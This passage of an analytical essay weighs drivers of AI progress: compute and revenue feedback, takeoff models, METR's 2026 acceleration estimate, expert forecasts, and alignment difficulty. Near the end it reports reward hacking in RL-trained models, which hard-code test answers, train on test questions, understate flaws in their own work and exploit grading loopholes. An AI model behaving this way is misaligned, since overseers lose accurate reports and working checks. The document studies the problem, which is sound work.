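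The objection is right about the best method known in a given year, but not about the full set of methods that would work if someone tried them. Research money affects how soon people find these methods but doesn't change which ones exist. Higher precision, for example, would have raised the ceiling whether or not anyone had paid to discover it.

The technical part is therefore a driver over a year or two, when developers mostly use methods they already have. Returns to scaling in 2035 will depend partly on research budgets until then, which in turn depend on revenue, investors and regulation. Over that longer period, returns to research are more independent than returns to scaling.

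Governments can also affect the curve through data. A copyright ruling that kept books out of training sets would reduce D, which only changes an input. But if models learned less per word from the remaining text, the constants in the formula would change too.

### From capability to revenue to chips

The case for treating input growth as an independent driver is weaker, because input growth depends on the capability it helps to produce. Better models bring in revenue, which companies use to buy chips to train still better models. If a company spends $10 billion on compute, earns $15 billion from the resulting model and puts 80% of that into more compute, its next budget is $12 billion. If the model earns only $11 billion, the next budget is $8.8 billion, less than the company spent the first time. Whether spending grows or shrinks depends partly on technical returns, but also on customer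 demand and competitors' prices.

The loop grew quickly in 2026. Epoch AI put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion by August. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the amended prospectus it filed in November for its stock market listing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but that rate still compounds to almost fivefold a year.

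The filing also shows how the loop could weaken. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed short-term compute contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. The loss is a poor measure of the business's health because it included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by roughly $600 million between the two quarters, may be a better sign of pressure. When rivals force prices down, the same capability brings in less money to spend on compute.

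Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand, so its revenue has covered most of its costs so far. But that cash would cover only about a seventh of the commitments, and the rest depends on future revenue or on investment that hasn't been committed.

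Much of the hardware belongs to larger companies. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If all the spending went on chips, the four companies would be adding about 2.7 times as much compute as a year earlier (1.84 × 1.49). Some of the spending goes on buildings and other things, but this estimate is close to the 2.5-fold growth in the compute of newly sold chips.

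Training compute has grown faster than performance per dollar because leading developers have also increased their budgets. Epoch AI reports that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar gives about 5.2, which roughly matches the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Most of the growth has therefore come from higher spending.

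Developers' use of compute can't grow faster than the world's chip supply forever. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If they used 40%, and their use grew fivefold in a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would then use 80%. They could not double their share again the following year, and from then on their use could grow only about as fast as the total.

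### What enters the loop from outside

Chips and data centres are the most visible outside limits on scaling. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers had delivered capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft wanted more capacity than it could get, so neither weak technical returns nor a shortage of money was holding it back in this case.

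The supply of compute responds to spending, but slowly. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough electricity for about a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that one that size takes about two years to build. Much of the compute available in 2028 will therefore come from decisions that companies made in 2026, and a forecaster looking two years ahead can treat most of it as given. Over ten years, companies can build chip factories and power stations in response to demand, so supply becomes part of the feedback loop.

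How long a training run can usefully last also limits growth in compute. Epoch AI found that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold each year, and argues that runs of more than about nine months waste money. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped lengthening runs and changed nothing else, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. They could make up the difference by using more chips at once, which would put more pressure on chip supply.

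The stock of good public text written by people is also finite, and Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Money can't enlarge this stock quickly, but it can buy substitutes such as AI-written text. Reinforcement learning also depends more on problems with checkable answers than on new text. The data limit therefore applies to the 2022 formula, but it is less certain to limit AI progress as a whole.

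Interest rates affect the loop because the companies involved are spending more cash than they bring in. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left over after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to Chittum. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports minus $9.1 billion for Google's parent company in one quarter. A company in this position has to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. Central banks set interest rates mainly with inflation and jobs in mind, so a sharp rise would be close to an intervention on input growth. It would make the next data centre more expensive without changing the scaling curve. The test would be imperfect, because customers would also have less to spend on AI.

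Investors' expectations are harder to classify as inside or outside the loop. In late October 2026 Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in a day, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum attributes the fall partly to disappointing growth in search advertising, which seems to have little to do with returns to scaling. That would make the fall an outside shock. But investors also worried that AI was taking business from Google's search engine. If they were right, AI progress helped cause the fall, and some of the shock came from inside the loop.

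### Forecasts that change what they predict

Data centres take so long to build that companies must order compute for customers they don't have yet. Fortune (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the risk of ordering too much. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but he expected the company to go bankrupt if it bought compute for another tenfold rise and revenue grew only fivefold. For example, a company with $10 billion of revenue might order $100 billion of compute and then earn $50 billion. A company that orders too little has to turn customers away or pay short-term prices. The compute that exists in 2028 therefore depends on what people believed in 2026 about 2028.

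A shared forecast can help bring about the progress it predicts, as Moore's law seems to have done for chips. If rapid AI progress were widely expected, power companies and chipmakers might expand in time to support it.

Heavy spending is weak evidence for the forecasts behind it. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing most are often the ones predicting the fastest progress, so their forecasts and budgets reinforce each other. Fear of a rival can also lead firms to spend heavily, even when they are less confident in rapid progress. A company that gives it a 20% chance may still build the data centre if coming second would ruin the company.

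Belief can directly affect only the economic part of the crux. If every investor thought that halving the reducible loss took a thousand times the compute, when it really took a million, they might pay for the thousandfold increase, but the loss would fall less than they expected. Revenue would fall short, and companies with long contracts might have to cut their research as well as their chip orders.

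Mistaken pessimism about scaling is harder to correct than mistaken optimism. Optimistic investors fund the training run that tests their forecast, but if investors wrongly decide that scaling has ended, it might be that nobody trains the model that would prove them wrong.

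## Are arrival dates and takeoff speed drivers or results?

Arrival dates and takeoff speeds are the numbers people quote most when they argue about AI, but in forecasters' quantitative models they are results. Forecasters estimate how much computing power and research effort developers will have, how hard the remaining problems are, and how much AI will help to solve them. They then use the model to calculate a date and a speed from those estimates. If two people who use such models disagree about the date, they must also disagree about at least one of the inputs or about how the inputs combine.

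### Two outputs of one calculation

Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known early model of takeoff and described it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The model's numbers are out of date, but its structure shows where dates and speeds come from.

Davidson estimated how much effective compute developers would need to train an AI that could do every cognitive task people do, and how much they would need for one that could do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value. His best guess was that full automation would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. He defined takeoff as the time between the two.

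The model advances in small time steps. In each step, developers spend more on training, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so effective compute grows and AI can do more tasks. Automating tasks in chip design and AI research makes chips and algorithms improve faster in the next step, and automating tasks in the wider economy gives it more money to spend on AI. Davidson's central estimate was a takeoff of about three years. The inputs that mattered most were the effective compute required for full automation, the distance between the two thresholds, and the returns to research.

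A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how the outputs depend on the inputs. In this version, 20% automation requires a hundred times today's effective compute, and full automation requires a million times. Effective compute grows tenfold a year at first, then a hundredfold a year after 20% automation, because AI then helps with the research. The other rows of the table each vary this scenario.

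| Assumptions | 20% automation | Full automation | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| AI doesn't help with research | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |
| 20% automation requires only ten times today's effective compute | Year 1 | Year 3.5 | 2.5 years |
| Both thresholds are a hundred times higher, and growth slows after year 2 (to 3.2-fold a year, then tenfold with AI's help) | Year 6 | Year 10 | 4 years |

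The arrival date and takeoff speed in each row follow from the inputs. The third row is unusual because full automation arrives earlier than in the first row but takeoff is slower. AI becomes useful for research sooner, then has further to go to reach full automation. In the last row, a late arrival goes with a slow takeoff. So whether early arrival and fast takeoff go together depends on which input differs between the futures.

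### First coding, then research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's newer model, which calculates arrival dates and takeoff speeds together. The model has three stages. AI first automates coding, and then research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. In the third stage, an intelligence explosion may follow.

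The inputs include growth in computing power and the human research workforce. The model adds the work of AI coders to that of human coders to get total coding labour. More labour and better taste improve the algorithms, which raises effective compute. That in turn improves the AI coders and their taste further. The first major output is the date of the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

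To calculate that date, the modellers need to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. At first they inferred this from time horizons, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would take. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that both now thought time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also now required an Automated Coder to complete one-year tasks with 80% reliability, rather than three-year tasks. At a steady doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings his date forward by a little over six months.

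In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) switched to a measure they trust more, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They assume that uplift minus one, the part AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the added part, and a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after an adjustment, the same growth would take 15 months. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only about three and a half months at the five-month doubling time. An error in the doubling time can therefore shift the arrival date more than a large error in the required uplift.

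Takeoff depends on further inputs, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Lifland's median for this was 2.3 on the model's scale, and Kokotajlo's was 3. The August version also simulated the training runs that developers need before they can benefit from a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The structure of a model can matter as much as its inputs. When the group replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with the December 2025 model, its forecast dates shifted later by three to five years, mostly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation. Anyone who quotes only the resulting date relies on that assumption without stating it.

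### When does progress speed itself up?

Both models contain a loop in which AI improves the research that improves AI. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on the returns to research.

Let S be the level of AI software, so that doubling S means the same chips do twice as much useful work. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then proportional to S. If doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate of software by 2^a, then a measures the payoff to research effort. But better software is harder to improve, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^b, then b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Putting the two together, with k as a constant:

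growth rate of S = k × S^a × S^(−b) = k × S^(a − b)

The growth rate here is a percentage per year, so at a constant rate every doubling would take the same time. If a is greater than b, the growth rate rises as S rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If a is less than b, each doubling takes longer.

Suppose a is 0.6. If b is 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If b is 0.8, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so the next doubling takes about 15% more time. When the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 3.7 years if b is 0.5 and 10.1 years if b is 0.8. If every doubling took six months, ten would take five years.

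Whether a exceeds b determines only whether progress accelerates, though it is sometimes treated as the dividing line between fast and slow takeoff. If a exceeds b by 0.1, the acceleration is rather gentle, and the doubling time halves only after ten doublings. A takeoff of a few months would require a large margin or a very short first doubling. Physical limits would also eventually stop the acceleration, since a given chip can do only so much useful work.

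Research returns, like the technical side of scaling, come close to being a driver because neither policy nor money can change how hard the undiscovered ideas are to find. Forecasters can't observe a and b directly. They have to infer them from past research, which is difficult because the number of researchers, the supply of chips and the quality of algorithms all grew together.

### Experiments need computing power

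The derivation assumed that research effort could grow even if the number of chips stayed fixed. But AI researchers, human or artificial, test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Adding researchers without adding chips would therefore leave them waiting longer to run their tests.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which both are equally important:

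research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

Ten times the labour with the same compute then gives 3.2 times the output. If the formula makes labour and compute harder to substitute for each other, for example by using their harmonic mean, the same increase gives only 1.8 times the output, and unlimited labour could at most double output.

The difference can turn a loop that speeds up into one that slows down. Suppose a is 0.6 when labour and experiment compute grow together, and b is 0.5. If experiment compute is fixed instead, the payoff halves under Cotra's formula, and a falls to 0.3. That is below b, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

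People who expect rapid progress reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with half the compute, a laboratory can run twice as many tests of that size. This reply is more convincing if small tests are informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the latest ones, each test needs more compute as those models grow, which offsets some of the savings.

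*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether research labour can substitute for compute. In the baseline estimate, the two were substitutes, which would allow software to accelerate without more chips. When the estimate accounted for the growing size of frontier models, they were complements, which would tend to hold software back. Data from four companies over about a decade are too limited to choose between the estimates, and no company in that period had AI that could do much research.

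By 2026 companies had better evidence, but it was mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes compute as a "gating factor" that may become more important as AI removes other bottlenecks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's researchers studied Anthropic that autumn and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both can be true, because a bottleneck that doesn't stop acceleration in 2027 can still become more limiting as research labour becomes abundant. Takeoff forecasts depend on when that happens.

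### How much research AI does already

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. The company also reported that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

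In November, OpenAI reported in a second *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

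If a project needs every kind of work, the kinds that AI does badly soon take up most of the time. As a rough calculation, if AI did 46% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.46), or 1.9, times as fast. At 79% it would go 4.8 times as fast, and at 25% only 1.3 times. This leaves out the time people save when agents do part of a task, the extra experiments that cheap labour makes worthwhile, and the time people spend checking the agents' work. It is still a reason not to treat three agent-workdays per human workday as a fourfold increase in research.

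Counting tasks doesn't show whether AI itself is improving faster. To measure that, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

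Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. Outsiders can't check that guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

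If METR is right about the overall pace, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, explains why. Effective compute is the product of training compute and software. If software used to supply half of all progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. If software used to supply two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.

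Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. Under her square-root formula, research labour must then be four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Her very uncertain estimate is an uplift of about tenfold, close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff reported informally.

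A tenfold uplift is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 46%, even though the companies and measures differ. Either agents save a lot of time on tasks they can't finish alone, or the uplift is smaller and something else explains part of Anthropic's faster progress. METR's finding still counts against the tightest version of the compute bottleneck, in which unlimited labour could at most double the rate of software improvement. Under that limit, AI labour alone could not have produced the 2.5- to 3-fold increase that a true doubling of progress would require.

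### Why the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027

Five days after METR's report came out on 5 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecasts forward sharply. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. This milestone is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

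Their reasoning starts from METR's two estimates. If progress is 1.9 times its normal pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. An AI-driven speedup to 1.7 times the normal pace is five months ahead of that scenario.

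They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only futures with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
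| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

In the first method, the modellers condition on the observation by discarding the simulated futures that don't match it. Most of the remaining futures have inputs that favour rapid automation, so the evidence changes the modellers' view of both the arrival date and takeoff speed, without one having caused the other. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted arrival moved later because the remaining futures had slower growth.

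The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all of them rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true pace were only 1.3 times the historical one. If AI were still responsible for 80% of the increase, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, much closer to what the group had expected before its revision. The group published quickly, warned of possible errors in the modelling, and could not firmly identify why its earlier model had been wrong. Its revision is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but most of the revision depends on data from one company in one year.

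Other forecasters were already moving in the same direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. That is still much lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate for a similar milestone.

### Why an expert panel gives a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25%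 chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, a person who held the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the dates refer to different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to be good at one job inside one company, while LEAP's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks. It must also be for sale and cost no more than five times the price of human labour. Definitions can move dates by decades. In an earlier survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues add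 that the wording of a question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

But definitions can't explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, and that is a more demanding standard of ability than LEAP's. Some of the remaining difference may come from timing, because the panel answered six months before METR's report, and from the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody slows development. Even so, a large disagreement about how AI will progress remains.

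The panel's record on short-term questions suggests that its dates may be too late. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this score meant solving five problems out of fifteen, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest. In the 2026 survey, experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

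The panel's underestimates of scores on coding tests don't prove that it is wrong about law, management or medicine, where tasks are less like tests. It would be more useful to ask the panel about the feedback loop itself. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in effective compute would be if AI were outperforming human researchers in month-long, open-ended projects. The median probability was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters, so most of them thought that even very capable AI researchers would probably not triple the pace. Both groups also doubted that the supply of physical computing power would grow much faster. Someone with those views about the loop will predict later arrival dates and a slower takeoff than Kokotajlo does, even if the two agree about everything AI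 can do today.

### Do early arrival and fast takeoff go together?

People who expect AI soon usually expect a fast takeoff as well, mainly because the same inputs favour both. High research returns let AI contribute more before full automation, which brings the date forward, and let it improve itself faster afterwards. Low requirements for human-level AI also favour both. If developers can reach it in the next few years, they will do so while budgets for chips and researchers are still growing quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and human labour to slow, so both would contribute less to a later takeoff. The last row of the table of invented scenarios shows this pattern.

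OpenAI argued in the other direction in 2023, suggesting that shorter timelines were likely to go with a slower takeoff because less spare computing power would have accumulated. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, a four-year delay in human-level AI means sixteen times as many chips when it arrives. Developers could run sixteen times as many automated researchers on them, or give each one sixteen times as much compute for experiments.

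The chips don't have to be idle for this to work, as long as companies can move them from other uses. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59% in the following week, and about 85% of what was freed went to other models. The same flexibility would let a company move chips to AI researchers once those researchers were good enough.

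The two arguments are about different questions. An early date is a clue that takeoff will be fast, but delaying AI from 2028 to 2032 would not make the research harder. The delay would probably make takeoff faster if chip production continued in the meantime, but this effect would disappear if the delay also stopped the growth in chips. The correlation between early dates and fast takeoffs is therefore a poor guide to what a pause would do, and advocates of a pause need to specify which inputs it would stop.

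The size of the effect also depends on how tightly compute limits research. If experiments are the main constraint, spare chips matter a great deal and an early start would slow takeoff. If AI labour can replace most experiments, extra chips can still run more AI researchers, but diminishing returns to labour may make those chips less valuable.

### What takeoff drives once it begins

On a strict definition, takeoff begins when AI can do most of the work of AI research, and OpenAI's figures suggest that in October 2026 its agents could not. But the feedback that would drive a takeoff has already begun to affect decisions. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automated research a plausible cause. The company told investors in its stock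 market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

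Takeoff speed therefore passes the intervention test, even though it is an output of every model that includes it. If takeoff were faster for some unrelated reason, companies would reach their safety thresholds sooner, and researchers and legislators would have less time to respond. Takeoff speed thus mediates much of the effect of research returns and computing power.

How much a takeoff sustains itself depends on a and b. If a exceeds b, AI's contribution to research keeps growing relative to what people and new chips add, and capability in one year increasingly determines capability in the next. Events outside the loop, such as a bad year for investment, matter less and less. If b exceeds a, the boost from automated research fades, and progress slows towards the pace that new chips and new spending can support. A burst of rapid progress may still look like the start of an explosion for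 a year or more, and METR's data from 2026 would fit the early stages of either about equally well.

An arrival date has less causal power than a takeoff. It is the date when capability crosses a chosen threshold, so moving the threshold changes the date without changing what AI can do. But beliefs about the date affect what people do before it comes. Lifland and colleagues responded to their forecast by urging companies to pause or slow frontier development, and a government that believed the forecast might act in 2026 because of what it expected in 2027, even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

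## Does alignment difficulty depend on how fast AI advances?

Alignment difficulty is the amount of work needed to learn how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Carlsmith's premise that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones is about difficulty in this sense. A fast takeoff would leave researchers less time for the work, but that does not by itself make alignment more difficult, as people sometimes conclude. Whether anyone finishes in time depends on the difficulty and also on how much time there is, how many researchers work on the problem, how much AI helps them, and whether developers use the results.

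### Two, ten or two hundred team-years

Suppose five teams work on alignment, and dangerously capable AI will arrive in either one year or five. The teams can do 5 team-years of work in the first case and 25 in the second. Nobody knows whether solving alignment would take 2, 10 or 200 team-years.

| Work required | Time five teams need | One-year window | Five-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 team-years | About 5 months | Solved | Solved |
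| 10 team-years | 2 years | Not solved | Solved |
| 200 team-years | 40 years | Not solved | Not solved |

The work required is the same in both windows, so the arrival date has no effect on difficulty. It changes the outcome only if the problem needs 10 team-years. In general, the longer window raises the chance of success by the probability that the work required lies between 5 and 25 team-years. Someone who gives each row a one-third chance should expect four extra years to raise the chance of success from one third to two thirds. Someone who gives the rows 45%, 10% and 45% should expect a rise only from 45% to 55%. These two people could agree about when AI will arrive and still disagree about whether a delay is worthwhile.

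Failure would also be evidence that the problem is hard, though the short window would not have made it hard. If the cases start out equally likely and the teams fail after a year, the easy case is ruled out, and the chance that the problem needs 200 team-years rises from a third to a half.

The table assumes that ten teams could do in one year what five teams do in two. But researchers may have to train a model, see how it misbehaves, work out why, change the training and then train another model. Suppose that three years of the ten-team-year problem consist of such steps, which one team must take in order, and that all five teams can share the other seven team-years afterwards. The time required is then

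3 + 7/5 = 4.4 years

This still fits within the five-year window. If the teams had only one year, they would fail no matter how many others joined them, because even a thousand teams would need slightly more than three years. Hiring more people therefore can't fully make up for an early arrival date.

### What an extra year is worth

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take about 50 years to solve. This steady decline is consistent with the example above, in which extra years often make no difference. If a forecaster spreads probability evenly over the number of years the problem might take, each extra year is equally likely to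 be the one in which it is solved, so the estimated risk falls by the same amount each year.

Delay also carries risk, because other dangers continue in the meantime and an aligned superintelligence might have removed them. By McAleese's figures, a delay lowers total risk if those other dangers add less than about 1% a year. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards add far less, about 1 in 10,000 a century, or 0.0001% a year. New technologies such as synthetic biology might add close to 1% a year.

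McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and some years of research may be worth much more than others. Researchers tend to find the easy results first, which makes early years more productive. But the field is growing, and later experiments are more relevant because they use systems more like the first superintelligence. If relevance matters most, takeoff speed could be more important than the arrival date. Twenty years of warning followed by a six-month takeoff might leave less useful research time than ten years followed by a four-year takeoff.

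### The case that difficulty is independent

The argument for treating alignment difficulty as a driver resembles the argument about technical returns to scaling. If a developer trains the same model on the same data with the same rewards, the trained model should have the same tendencies in 2037 as in 2027. If a government postponed every training run by two years and changed nothing else, researchers would have time to do more of the alignment work, but the total amount needed would stay the same.

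Some of the best-known reasons for expecting alignment to be hard would, if true, apply to a superintelligence built in any year. McAleese takes several of them from Bostrom, including the claims that a system can be intelligent without having good goals and that almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think it could take decades of dedicated research to be justifiably confident that AI development is safe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. If they are right, whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2032 makes little difference, and only a much longer delay would help.

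### Different methods, different problems

One objection to this argument is that developers have to align the particular systems their methods produce, and different methods might produce systems with different faults. A model that has only learned to predict text will tend to imitate the people who wrote it, including their mistakes and lies. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score from a grader, usually an automated one, so a model trained this way may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

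According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, misalignment in practice increasingly looks like an effort to score well. For example, AIs write the answers to known test cases directly into their programs, train models on the test questions, and play down problems with their own work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes an experiment with four training games that each contained a loophole, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance for the model to grade itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

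These results suggest one way speed could affect difficulty itself. A developer in a hurry may check its training tasks less carefully and leave more loopholes in them, and the resulting model would need more work to align.

### Why some traits spread in training

How common a behaviour becomes depends on how common it was at the start and how well it pays. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this with an equation based on population genetics. If p is the share of answers that show the behaviour, its log-odds are L = ln(p/(1 − p)). Let g be the behaviour's advantage in reward over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations. Each batch of training then changes L by approximately

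ΔL = c × g

where c is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

Suppose c × g is 0.01. A behaviour that starts in 1% of answers will appear in 80% of them after 600 batches, while one that starts in 0.01% will appear in only 4%. After 1,200 batches, both will appear in more than 90%. So a model's state before reinforcement learning matters a great deal in a short run but less in a long one, provided the advantage lasts.

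Beam's developers found that a model's behaviours before reinforcement learning helped to predict its behaviours afterwards, though some became much more or less common. Accounting for each behaviour's advantage improved their predictions. They fitted the constant in their equation to a single run and compared the equation's predictions with 318 runs. The equation accurately predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also emphasises starting conditions and describes a "rich-get-richer" effect.

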